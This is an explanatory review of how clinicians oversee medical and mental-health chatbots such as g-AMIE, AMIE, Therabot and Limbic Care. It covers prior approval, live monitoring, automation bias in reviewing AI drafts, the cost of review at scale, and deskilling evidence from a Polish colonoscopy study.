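*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* used 60 written cases in its trial. Physician assistants diagnose and treat patients under varying degrees of supervision, and half the cases involved conditions that UK guidance expects them to handle independently. The other half involved conditions outside that range. An actor played the patient in each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant.

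The 20 primary care physicians were early in their careers, with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants had medians of eight and six years. Both groups had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE, so they interviewed by text, gave no individual advice, and wrote a note and a message for someone else to approve. Another 20 more experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or a chatbot had done the interview. A further 19 rated the results.

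| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93% | 83% | 80% |

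An automated rater built on Google's Gemini model scored the first-ranked diagnoses, and physicians made the other judgements. g-AMIE covered 64 per cent of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, compared with 40 and 52 per cent in the two human groups. The actors also preferred g-AMIE, including for listening and empathy.

Stutz and Harris warn against concluding that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians. Doctors learn to test possible diagnoses as they question patients, and they are used to sharing their opinions. In the trial, they had to communicate by typing and withhold those opinions, and they weren't trained for either. The trial is better evidence for the narrower claim that a chatbot can take a history a physician finds usable and mostly avoid giving advice. Even for that claim, only one rater judged each interview. The patients were also actors who knew their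 symptoms from a script, whereas real patients may forget or misdescribe theirs, as participants in the Oxford trial did.

### Did the physician's review help?

Across all three groups, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 per cent of the sections they read. But their edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses rarely made them better, and in 22 per cent of cases made them worse. The independent raters judged the reviewing physician's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43 per cent, they thought the physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

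Flaws in prior approval explain at most part of this apparently poor result. When a list of diagnoses is already good, a reviewer can more easily make it worse than better. The physicians also had no training in the task, and they sometimes edited for different readers: the patient, the next doctor or billing staff. An independent rater with another reader in mind could easily dislike a sensible change.

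The reviewers also made corrections that the ratings may not have captured. g-AMIE sometimes invented or omitted details, about as often as the clinicians misremembered them. In one note, it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The researchers found that reviewers could consistently correct such errors. Reviewers also often added advice to seek more urgent care, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. These changes might matter more to a patient than the order of a list of diagnoses.

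The trial therefore leaves the value of the physician's review uncertain. It shows that a doctor with time to read can correct details, but the researchers did not set out to measure how often automation bias would lead a busy doctor to approve a dangerous mistake.

### What prior approval costs

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study, so a doctor could review five cases in the time needed for three consultations. The saving is modest, and it comes from comparing two separate studies. The baseline was also slow, since doctors don't normally interview patients by typing. Nobody has shown how much time the arrangement would save compared with an ordinary appointment.

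The trial didn't capture all the time that supervision would take. In about one in 15 g-AMIE cases, the reviewer did not accept the message, and a real patient would then have needed a follow-up consultation. Reviewers also wanted more options, such as ringing the patient, ordering a blood test or calling an ambulance, all of which would take time. They found the editing mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did. Shorter notes might help, but a reviewer would have to go back to the transcript to check any detail the system left out.

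Even so, prior approval seems practical where a doctor would otherwise have to take the history herself. K Health, a virtual care company, uses a related arrangement, according to the g-AMIE paper. Its chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician then reads the transcript and deals with the patient directly. The company issues no prescription without a physician's review. This arrangement preserves more contact between doctor and patient than g-AMIE does, but it probably saves less of the doctor's time.

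### Live monitoring: AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

Google next tested AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who had booked an urgent care appointment at the hospital's primary care clinic and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. Adam Rodman, the physician who discourages people from using a chatbot to judge an emergency, is one of the senior authors. He was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for.

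After taking the history, this version of AMIE told the patient which conditions might explain her symptoms without waiting for a physician's approval. It presented them as possibilities to discuss at the appointment. The researchers relied on live monitoring to protect patients from bad advice. One of seven board-certified internal medicine physicians watched the patient's screen during each chat, over a video call with the physician's own camera and microphone off.

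The supervisor had to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- She was immediately concerned that the patient might harm herself or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- She saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to end the session.

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stopped conversations could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If every patient had used AMIE, a rate of 3 per cent would have meant more than 40 stopped conversations.

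The supervising physicians never stopped a conversation, but they spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. Counting only stops therefore understates what the physicians contributed, since two of their three remarks concerned emergencies.

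The study's design may also have kept the number of interruptions low. The supervisor talked to the patient as soon as each chat ended, answered questions and corrected any errors. Supervisors could therefore let a doubtful remark pass when they might otherwise have had to interrupt.

### Diagnoses and opinions

Two patients missed their appointments, one because her symptoms had gone and the other because she was outside Massachusetts and state law did not allow the telehealth visit. Eight weeks after the other 98 visits, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the charts and decided on a final diagnosis for each patient. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 patients. It was among the first three for 73 patients and first for 55.

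Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had only the chat, so it tended to consider more possibilities, and ruling those out would have required more tests. The researchers did not show AMIE's treatment plans to patients or clinicians.

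The clinicians compared with AMIE could examine patients and consult their records, and many had also read AMIE's summary. In 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. If AMIE's list influenced that judgement, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, because AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

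Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat and were still better after the appointment. In interviews, they said the chat helped them organise their thoughts before a short visit. Most would be happy to use AMIE again, but fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Real patients rated their trust lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies, which is a good reason not to rely on actors to measure trust.

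The clinicians who saw the patients returned 60 surveys. In 16, they said they'd had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit, partly because staff had to send these by email. Clinicians described the preparation with AMIE as helpful in 75 per cent of the other 44 surveys and as somewhat harmful in only one. In 57 per cent of these 44, they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Clinicians compared the summaries with the work of a third-year medical student and liked being able to spend more of the visit on advice. Some complained that the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient twice.

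The 16 unread transcripts show a weakness in oversight that the safety count doesn't reflect. In the study, one clinician watched each patient's chat and another ran the appointment. When the second clinician did not get the transcript, she might not have known which diagnoses AMIE had suggested to the patient.

### What the Boston study cannot show

*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) acknowledges that the study can't support numerical claims about AMIE's benefit over the usual workflow, because it took place at one clinic and had no control group. We can't tell from it whether the chat improved any patient's diagnosis, shortened appointments or sped up recovery. The improvement in attitudes could also partly reflect the appeal of a new tool or the attention of a doctor after the chat.

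The patients were also unusually low-risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. No participant went on to emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognised an emergency, a task on which ChatGPT Health and newer models gave mixed results. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. They also knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge the chatbot or test its limits.

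Two more patients proved ineligible after the chat had begun, one because of a pregnancy-related matter and one because of a mental health concern. The visit reasons in their charts did not match what they wanted to discuss. People don't always tell the receptionist why they are coming, so a service that tries to keep an AI system safe by limiting which patients may use it could easily miss such mismatches without some check during the chat.

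### Can anyone afford to watch every chat?

Few clinics could copy the Boston arrangement. Even if the appointment itself ran more smoothly, live monitoring added a physician to each patient's care. That physician was needed for the whole conversation, the debriefing and often technical help at the beginning, and another clinician then handled the appointment. Supervisors reported that older patients often needed longer, because they typed slowly or had many medicines and illnesses to discuss. A thorough history is also most useful for these patients.

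Brodeur and colleagues call clinician supervision of every conversation resource intensive and recommend it as a gold standard for safety oversight. That makes sense for a first study in real patients, but one hundred conversations with low-risk patients are too few to determine when clinicians can stop supervising each one.

The g-AMIE paper describes a less demanding form of monitoring that Alan Health, a telehealth platform, has tried with its chatbot Mo. Patients choose whether to use Mo, and the company excludes high-risk conversations. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. At the end, the doctor reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient.

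This probably lets one doctor follow several conversations at once. But a patient may have 15 minutes to act on a bad reply before the doctor corrects it, which is tolerable for a mild rash but much less so for chest pain. The number of doctors on duty also still limits how many patients the system can serve. The g-AMIE researchers cite this bottleneck as their reason for moving the physician's work to after the interview.

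### Therapy: Therabot and Limbic Care

Therapy chatbots are even harder to monitor. AMIE patients booked their chats in advance, so a doctor could plan to be there. People write to therapy chatbots between sessions or in the middle of the night, so watching every conversation live would require clinicians on duty at all hours.

Nicholas Jacobson's team tried something close to clinician supervision of every conversation in its 2025 randomised trial of Therabot. Jacobson's phrase "human monitoring" does not make clear when the monitoring happened, and other researchers describe it in different ways. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) says that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's responses and intervened when they were inappropriate. Brodeur and colleagues add that staff contacted patients after an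 inappropriate response or when there was an immediate safety concern. The g-AMIE paper describes a mixture of automated and real-time oversight, in which a clinician could become involved within minutes.

According to these accounts, Therabot could reply without a clinician approving each message first, so a participant could read a bad answer before hearing the correction.

Staff had to step in 13 times to correct Therabot or give safety guidance, for example after it had offered inappropriate medical advice. This happened even though the chatbot was purpose-built, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist had curated its training material, and separate software screened messages for signs of a crisis. The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. The corrections suggest that careful training and participant selection do not remove the need for a person to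 check the chatbot's responses.

The 13 interventions also affect how we should interpret any improvement in participants' symptoms, because the trial tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Some participants might have done just as well without the clinicians, but a company that sells the same software without them can't claim that the trial tested its product.

Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that designs in which staff review every interaction are unlikely to scale. One alternative they suggest is software that flags risky conversations for a person to read. This would be much cheaper, but it works only if the software flags the right conversations. Therabot's clinicians avoided this limitation by reviewing every conversation.

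Limbic Care may be more affordable because it works inside an existing service. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) added the chatbot to routine group cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to recognise and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The chatbot combines GPT-4 with software that interprets what patients write, detects their emotional state and helps keep the conversation safe. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, clinicians supervised its use, and conversations were constantly monitored for harmful responses.

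Patients in this arrangement already see a therapist, paid by the service, at the group sessions. They can ask her about anything odd the chatbot says, and she already knows them if she needs to follow up on a worrying conversation. A stand-alone app would have to build that relationship from nothing. But how much the arrangement saves depends on what "constant monitoring" involves. If a clinician reads every message, the NHS faces the same staffing problem as the Therabot team. If software does most of the reading, the service is cheaper to run, but patients get less human supervision than the phrase suggests.

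### Most studies don't supervise the conversations

Therabot and Limbic Care are unusual among generative mental health chatbots. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of these chatbots from 11 countries, published between 2023 and 2025. They describe some form of human oversight during use in seven studies, and most of the other 14 reported no human monitoring during use. Limbic Care was the only chatbot they describe as embedded in a clinical service.

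Oversight varied a great deal even among the seven. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time. In ExpandXR, which uses AI characters for exposure therapy in augmented reality, a therapist controlled the whole session and could end it. Moderators monitored conversations with two other chatbots, Clare and Emohaa, and reviewed flagged content. ComPeer's team only stayed in contact with participants, which is a much weaker safeguard.

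The chatbot's response to a crisis mattered more when no one was monitoring the conversation, and how well the studies handled crises also varied. Some chatbots could not identify a crisis. Those with a crisis plan most often directed people to a helpline or emergency service. Clare also blocked further use of the app when it detected a safety concern. Several studies had no detailed plan beyond telling people to seek help elsewhere. In a test with simulated suicidal messages, a depression-screening chatbot called HopeBot offered generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

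Only two of the 21 studies had a formal process for recording adverse events, meaning harmful or unwanted incidents during use. One was the Therabot trial. The other tested a generative version of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, and recorded four instances of undesired behaviour but no serious harm. None of the studies defined what counts as an adverse event for a generative chatbot. This makes comparisons unreliable because teams that look for errors will report more of them, so a chatbot with 13 known interventions may well be safer than one with none on record.

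The review's last search was in July 2025, and it covers few commercial products, whose makers may use safeguards they haven't published. Some teams may also have monitored conversations without reporting it. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a team that had paid clinicians to read every message would have good reason to say so.

*Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later review of chatbots that offer psychological support to people with cancer, found human or expert oversight in 15 of 24 reports. But it counted several kinds of work as oversight, including help with developing or checking the chatbot's content. A nurse who approved the educational material before launch would count, even if nobody read any of the conversations afterwards. Only eight reports described a way to escalate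 a crisis or refer the patient to someone else, and four assessed safety or adverse events or planned to do so.

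## Do clinicians catch the errors they are asked to review?

A clinician who reads a chatbot's conversations or drafts protects patients only if she notices the errors. Researchers have planted errors for doctors to find, and the doctors often missed them.

The usual explanation is automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, aviation researchers first described this bias, and others later documented it among clinicians who use decision-support software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. A doctor makes an error of commission if she approves a lisinopril renewal although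 the chart shows very low blood pressure, and an error of omission if she overlooks an overdue kidney test because the chatbot's summary doesn't mention it.

### Four errors in 18 drafts

Biro and colleagues tested doctors on the replies that language models draft for patient portals, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

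- One misspelt the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary by the PcMED Project, reports that doctors who reviewed four faulty AI drafts missed two thirds of them on average. At least 65 per cent of the doctors missed each error, and between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

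These figures also imply that, for each error, at least one doctor in five edited the draft but left the error in. Edit counts could therefore easily mislead a hospital that uses them to check whether its doctors are reading the drafts.

The study included only 20 doctors and four errors, too few to give a precise miss rate for doctors in general. The errors also varied in seriousness, since a pharmacist or patient may well notice a misspelt drug name. But the doctors did no better on the most dangerous draft. Only five of the 20 flagged the reply about the child, which offered generic information about stomach viruses.

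### Why reviewers miss errors

Most of the 18 drafts were sound, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have made the doctors less vigilant. In their view, complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. Patients may still be safer with a more reliable system because it makes fewer mistakes, but the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them.

Language models also write wrong advice as smoothly as right advice. A hesitant or muddled note from a junior colleague can prompt a second look, but a chatbot's reply rarely offers that clue. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

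Checking a drafted reply takes longer than approving it. To judge a reply about a swollen calf, a doctor may have to open the chart, look for recent surgery and perhaps call the patient, but she can send the draft with one click. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

The reviewer is also limited by what the system recorded. Suppose a chatbot renewing lisinopril never asks about swelling of the lips or tongue, a rare but dangerous side effect. Nothing in the transcript will be false, so the doctor can find the problem only by noticing the missing question. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason. But the doctors in the message study caught omissions about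 as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

### What editing a draft does to the reply

An older study suggests that a draft can influence a doctor's judgement even when she edits it. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 generated 100 cases of cancer patients with questions about their symptoms, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of the questions themselves, then edited GPT-4's replies until they were fit to send.

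The oncologists thought the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1 per cent) and a risk of death in one (0.6 per cent). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. Two of the four errors planted in the later message study were of this kind.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. The edited versions were also closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. This matters because the drafts were less likely than the doctors' replies to include advice to come in for an assessment, and more likely to include education or self-care advice.

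Editing the drafts also made the doctors agree more with one another. Agreement between their replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the drafts to express their own. This consistency is welcome when a draft is right, but it also makes several doctors more likely to repeat the same mistake when a draft is wrong.

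GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 7.1 per cent figure is a poor guide to the drafts doctors get today. The effect on the doctors may well have persisted with newer models, because it doesn't depend on the model being bad. The draft was judged to save effort in three quarters of the assessments, and a doctor saves effort mainly by keeping the draft's wording.

### Doctors given wrong advice

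Randomised trials can measure the effect of bad advice more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial for which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

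Doctors who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those who got the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, against 76.1 per cent for the other group. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss in the faulty cases was about twice as large. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

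Doctors in the trial were still misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training, but the training may have helped, since there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. A doctor who recognised the bad advice and worked alone would still tend to score below a colleague who had been given the right answer, so some of the 14-point gap may reflect the lack of correct advice rather than misplaced trust.

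Misplaced trust probably explains at least part of why clinicians miss errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

Experience partly protects radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

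A larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is more encouraging about practising doctors. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from lead author Orson Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21 per cent, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

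The physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's work is nearly always in that position, since she starts from its draft or proposed diagnosis. The study therefore supports having experienced doctors consult an AI system more than it supports having them sign off on its decisions.

### Mistakes that doctors and AI share

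A doctor may approve a wrong answer because of automation bias or because she would have given the same answer herself. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often the second happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose illnesses were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors could see them in only about half.

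Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who could not see it, but the difference was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

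Clinicians may miss an AI system's error when the decision itself is hard. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 228 doctors. Those working without AI chose the best treatment for complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, only 47.1 per cent of the time. A doctor who would have chosen the wrong treatment has little reason to object when an AI system proposes it.

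*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) focuses on whether doctors and AI make the same mistakes. It argues that a second reader improves safety only if she does not fail on the same cases, for the same reasons, as the first. Telling doctors to be more vigilant would do little about shared mistakes, because a doctor may read carefully and still agree with the AI's error.

### Can warnings or a different display help?

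*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that improved doctors' performance. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

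The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues seem to have helped doctors doubt ChatGPT when it was wrong, because distrusting everything would probably have lowered their scores in the three cases where it was right. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score, because the same doctors saw both.

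The errors in the study may also have been easier for the traffic light to detect than those in practice, because the researchers inserted them and other language models had no particular reason to share them. When a chatbot makes a mistake on its own, models trained on similar text may well make the same one, and the light could then be green when the doctor most needs a warning.

Changing the format of AI advice has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI.

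Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw a single diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists in that group had better advice to follow.

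The ranked list had a larger effect. When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave it as their answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time. They may have assumed that somebody had already weighed the alternatives. But GPT-4 got only a handful of cases wrong in each format, and not the same ones, so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would prefer that AI systems not show users their reasoning. They argue that the steps a model displays may not be the ones that produced its answer, and that readers may mistake a fluent account for understanding. Their paper is conceptual, and seeing the reasoning did not make the radiologists noticeably easier to mislead. Their argument is still a good reason not to treat a plausible explanation as a check on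 the answer.

A display can also make people trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Those with one of the richer interfaces followed correct advice 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for those with the plainest. But they overrode wrong advice 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for the plainest-interface group.

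Prompting people to question their first impression does not reliably help either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which this technique, called cognitive forcing, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Xu's results suggest another approach, in which the doctor records her own opinion before seeing the AI's. But she would have to read the conversation and work out the diagnosis herself, which would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

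### What the catch rate means for a busy service

If a chatbot holds 1,000 conversations a day and makes a harmful error in 2 per cent of them, it makes 20 harmful errors a day. If clinicians review every conversation before the advice takes effect and catch 30 per cent of the errors, roughly the rate in the message study, 14 still reach patients. If they catch 90 per cent, two do. At two minutes per conversation, the review takes about 33 clinician hours a day, more than four clinicians can do in eight-hour shifts.

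Review may take longer than two minutes. *For the record* reports a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, reviewing the same 1,000 conversations would take 75 hours.

A better chatbot makes fewer errors, but each one takes longer to find. The table uses the same 1,000 conversations at two minutes each and adds a chatbot that makes a quarter as many errors.

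| Harmful errors per day | Share caught | Errors that reach patients per day | Review time for each error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30% | 14 | 5.6 hours |
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 1.9 hours |
| 5 | 30% | 3.5 | 22 hours |
| 5 | 90% | 0.5 | 7.4 hours |

With the better chatbot, a clinician would read an average of 200 conversations, nearly seven hours' work, to come across one error. It would be hard for her to stay alert and for her manager to justify the cost. Yet if her attention slipped and she caught 30 per cent of errors instead of 90 per cent, seven times as many would get through.

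The calculation also leaves out the harm reviewers can do. If the chatbot makes 20 errors a day, the other 980 conversations need no correction, and a reviewer who harmfully changed 2 per cent of those would introduce about as many errors as the chatbot made. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, more than two thirds of overrides were of correct advice, and reviewers of g-AMIE sometimes made good diagnoses worse. Most needless changes are probably harmless, but a service that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate the value of review.

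### Does this happen in live care?

Doctors may be more careful when a real patient could be hurt. They may also know the patient, and they can call the patient or ask a colleague. But the experiments contained far more errors than a usable chatbot should make. Errors affected four of 18 drafts in the message study, three of six cases in Qazi's trials, and 12 of 40 mammograms after an initial error-free set of ten. If reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare, doctors could do worse in practice than in these tests.

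Studies of real inboxes suggest that doctors don't simply send whatever the AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts they got between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that doctors in live pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Discarding a draft keeps any errors in it from reaching the patient, whether or not the doctor noticed them.

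This protection adds to staff workload. The New York system produced drafts for every message, including the 80 per cent that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and needless detail can also create extra editing for doctors. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), describes how clinicians must either edit poor drafts heavily, which adds to their workload, or let poor text reach patients.

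A doctor can't ignore a chatbot's interview with a patient as easily as a drafted message, because she would have to hold a new consultation rather than write 34 words herself. Low use of drafts is therefore weak evidence that doctors would be equally sceptical when supervising a chatbot.

A randomised trial in real clinics comes closer to that situation. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. To check whether doctors had copied its assessments, the researchers compared the notes of doctors who had its help with those of doctors who did not. They found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a dangerous mistake, because the researchers did not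 plant any.

Review works very well under some conditions. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Reviewers have good reason to stay alert when errors are that common, and a clinician who checks a note of her own consultation can compare it with what she remembers. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's interview has no such memory, because she wasn't there.

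Software can't simply take over the reviewer's job either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models used to check clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested made them reliable enough to use on individual notes. Doctors also miss many omissions, but apparently no more often than they miss other errors. The comparison is rough, because the doctors were checking messages to patients and the models were checking notes. A doctor may also know things that aren't in the text, such as that a patient always plays down his pain.

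## What do clinicians and patients lose when a machine takes first contact?

A doctor who knows that a patient always plays down his pain learned it by talking to him, probably over several years. If a chatbot takes over the opening conversation of each visit, the doctor has fewer chances to learn such things and gets less practice at interviewing patients. Trials of single conversations can't detect either loss, because both would build up slowly. The evidence on these losses is thinner than the evidence on missed errors, and some of it comes from areas of medicine far removed from these conversations.

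### Deskilling and the Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling happens when a professional loses skill by relying on a machine. The most discussed evidence for it in medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools mark suspected growths on the video during the examination.

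Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The same doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

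Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether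 they were rushing.

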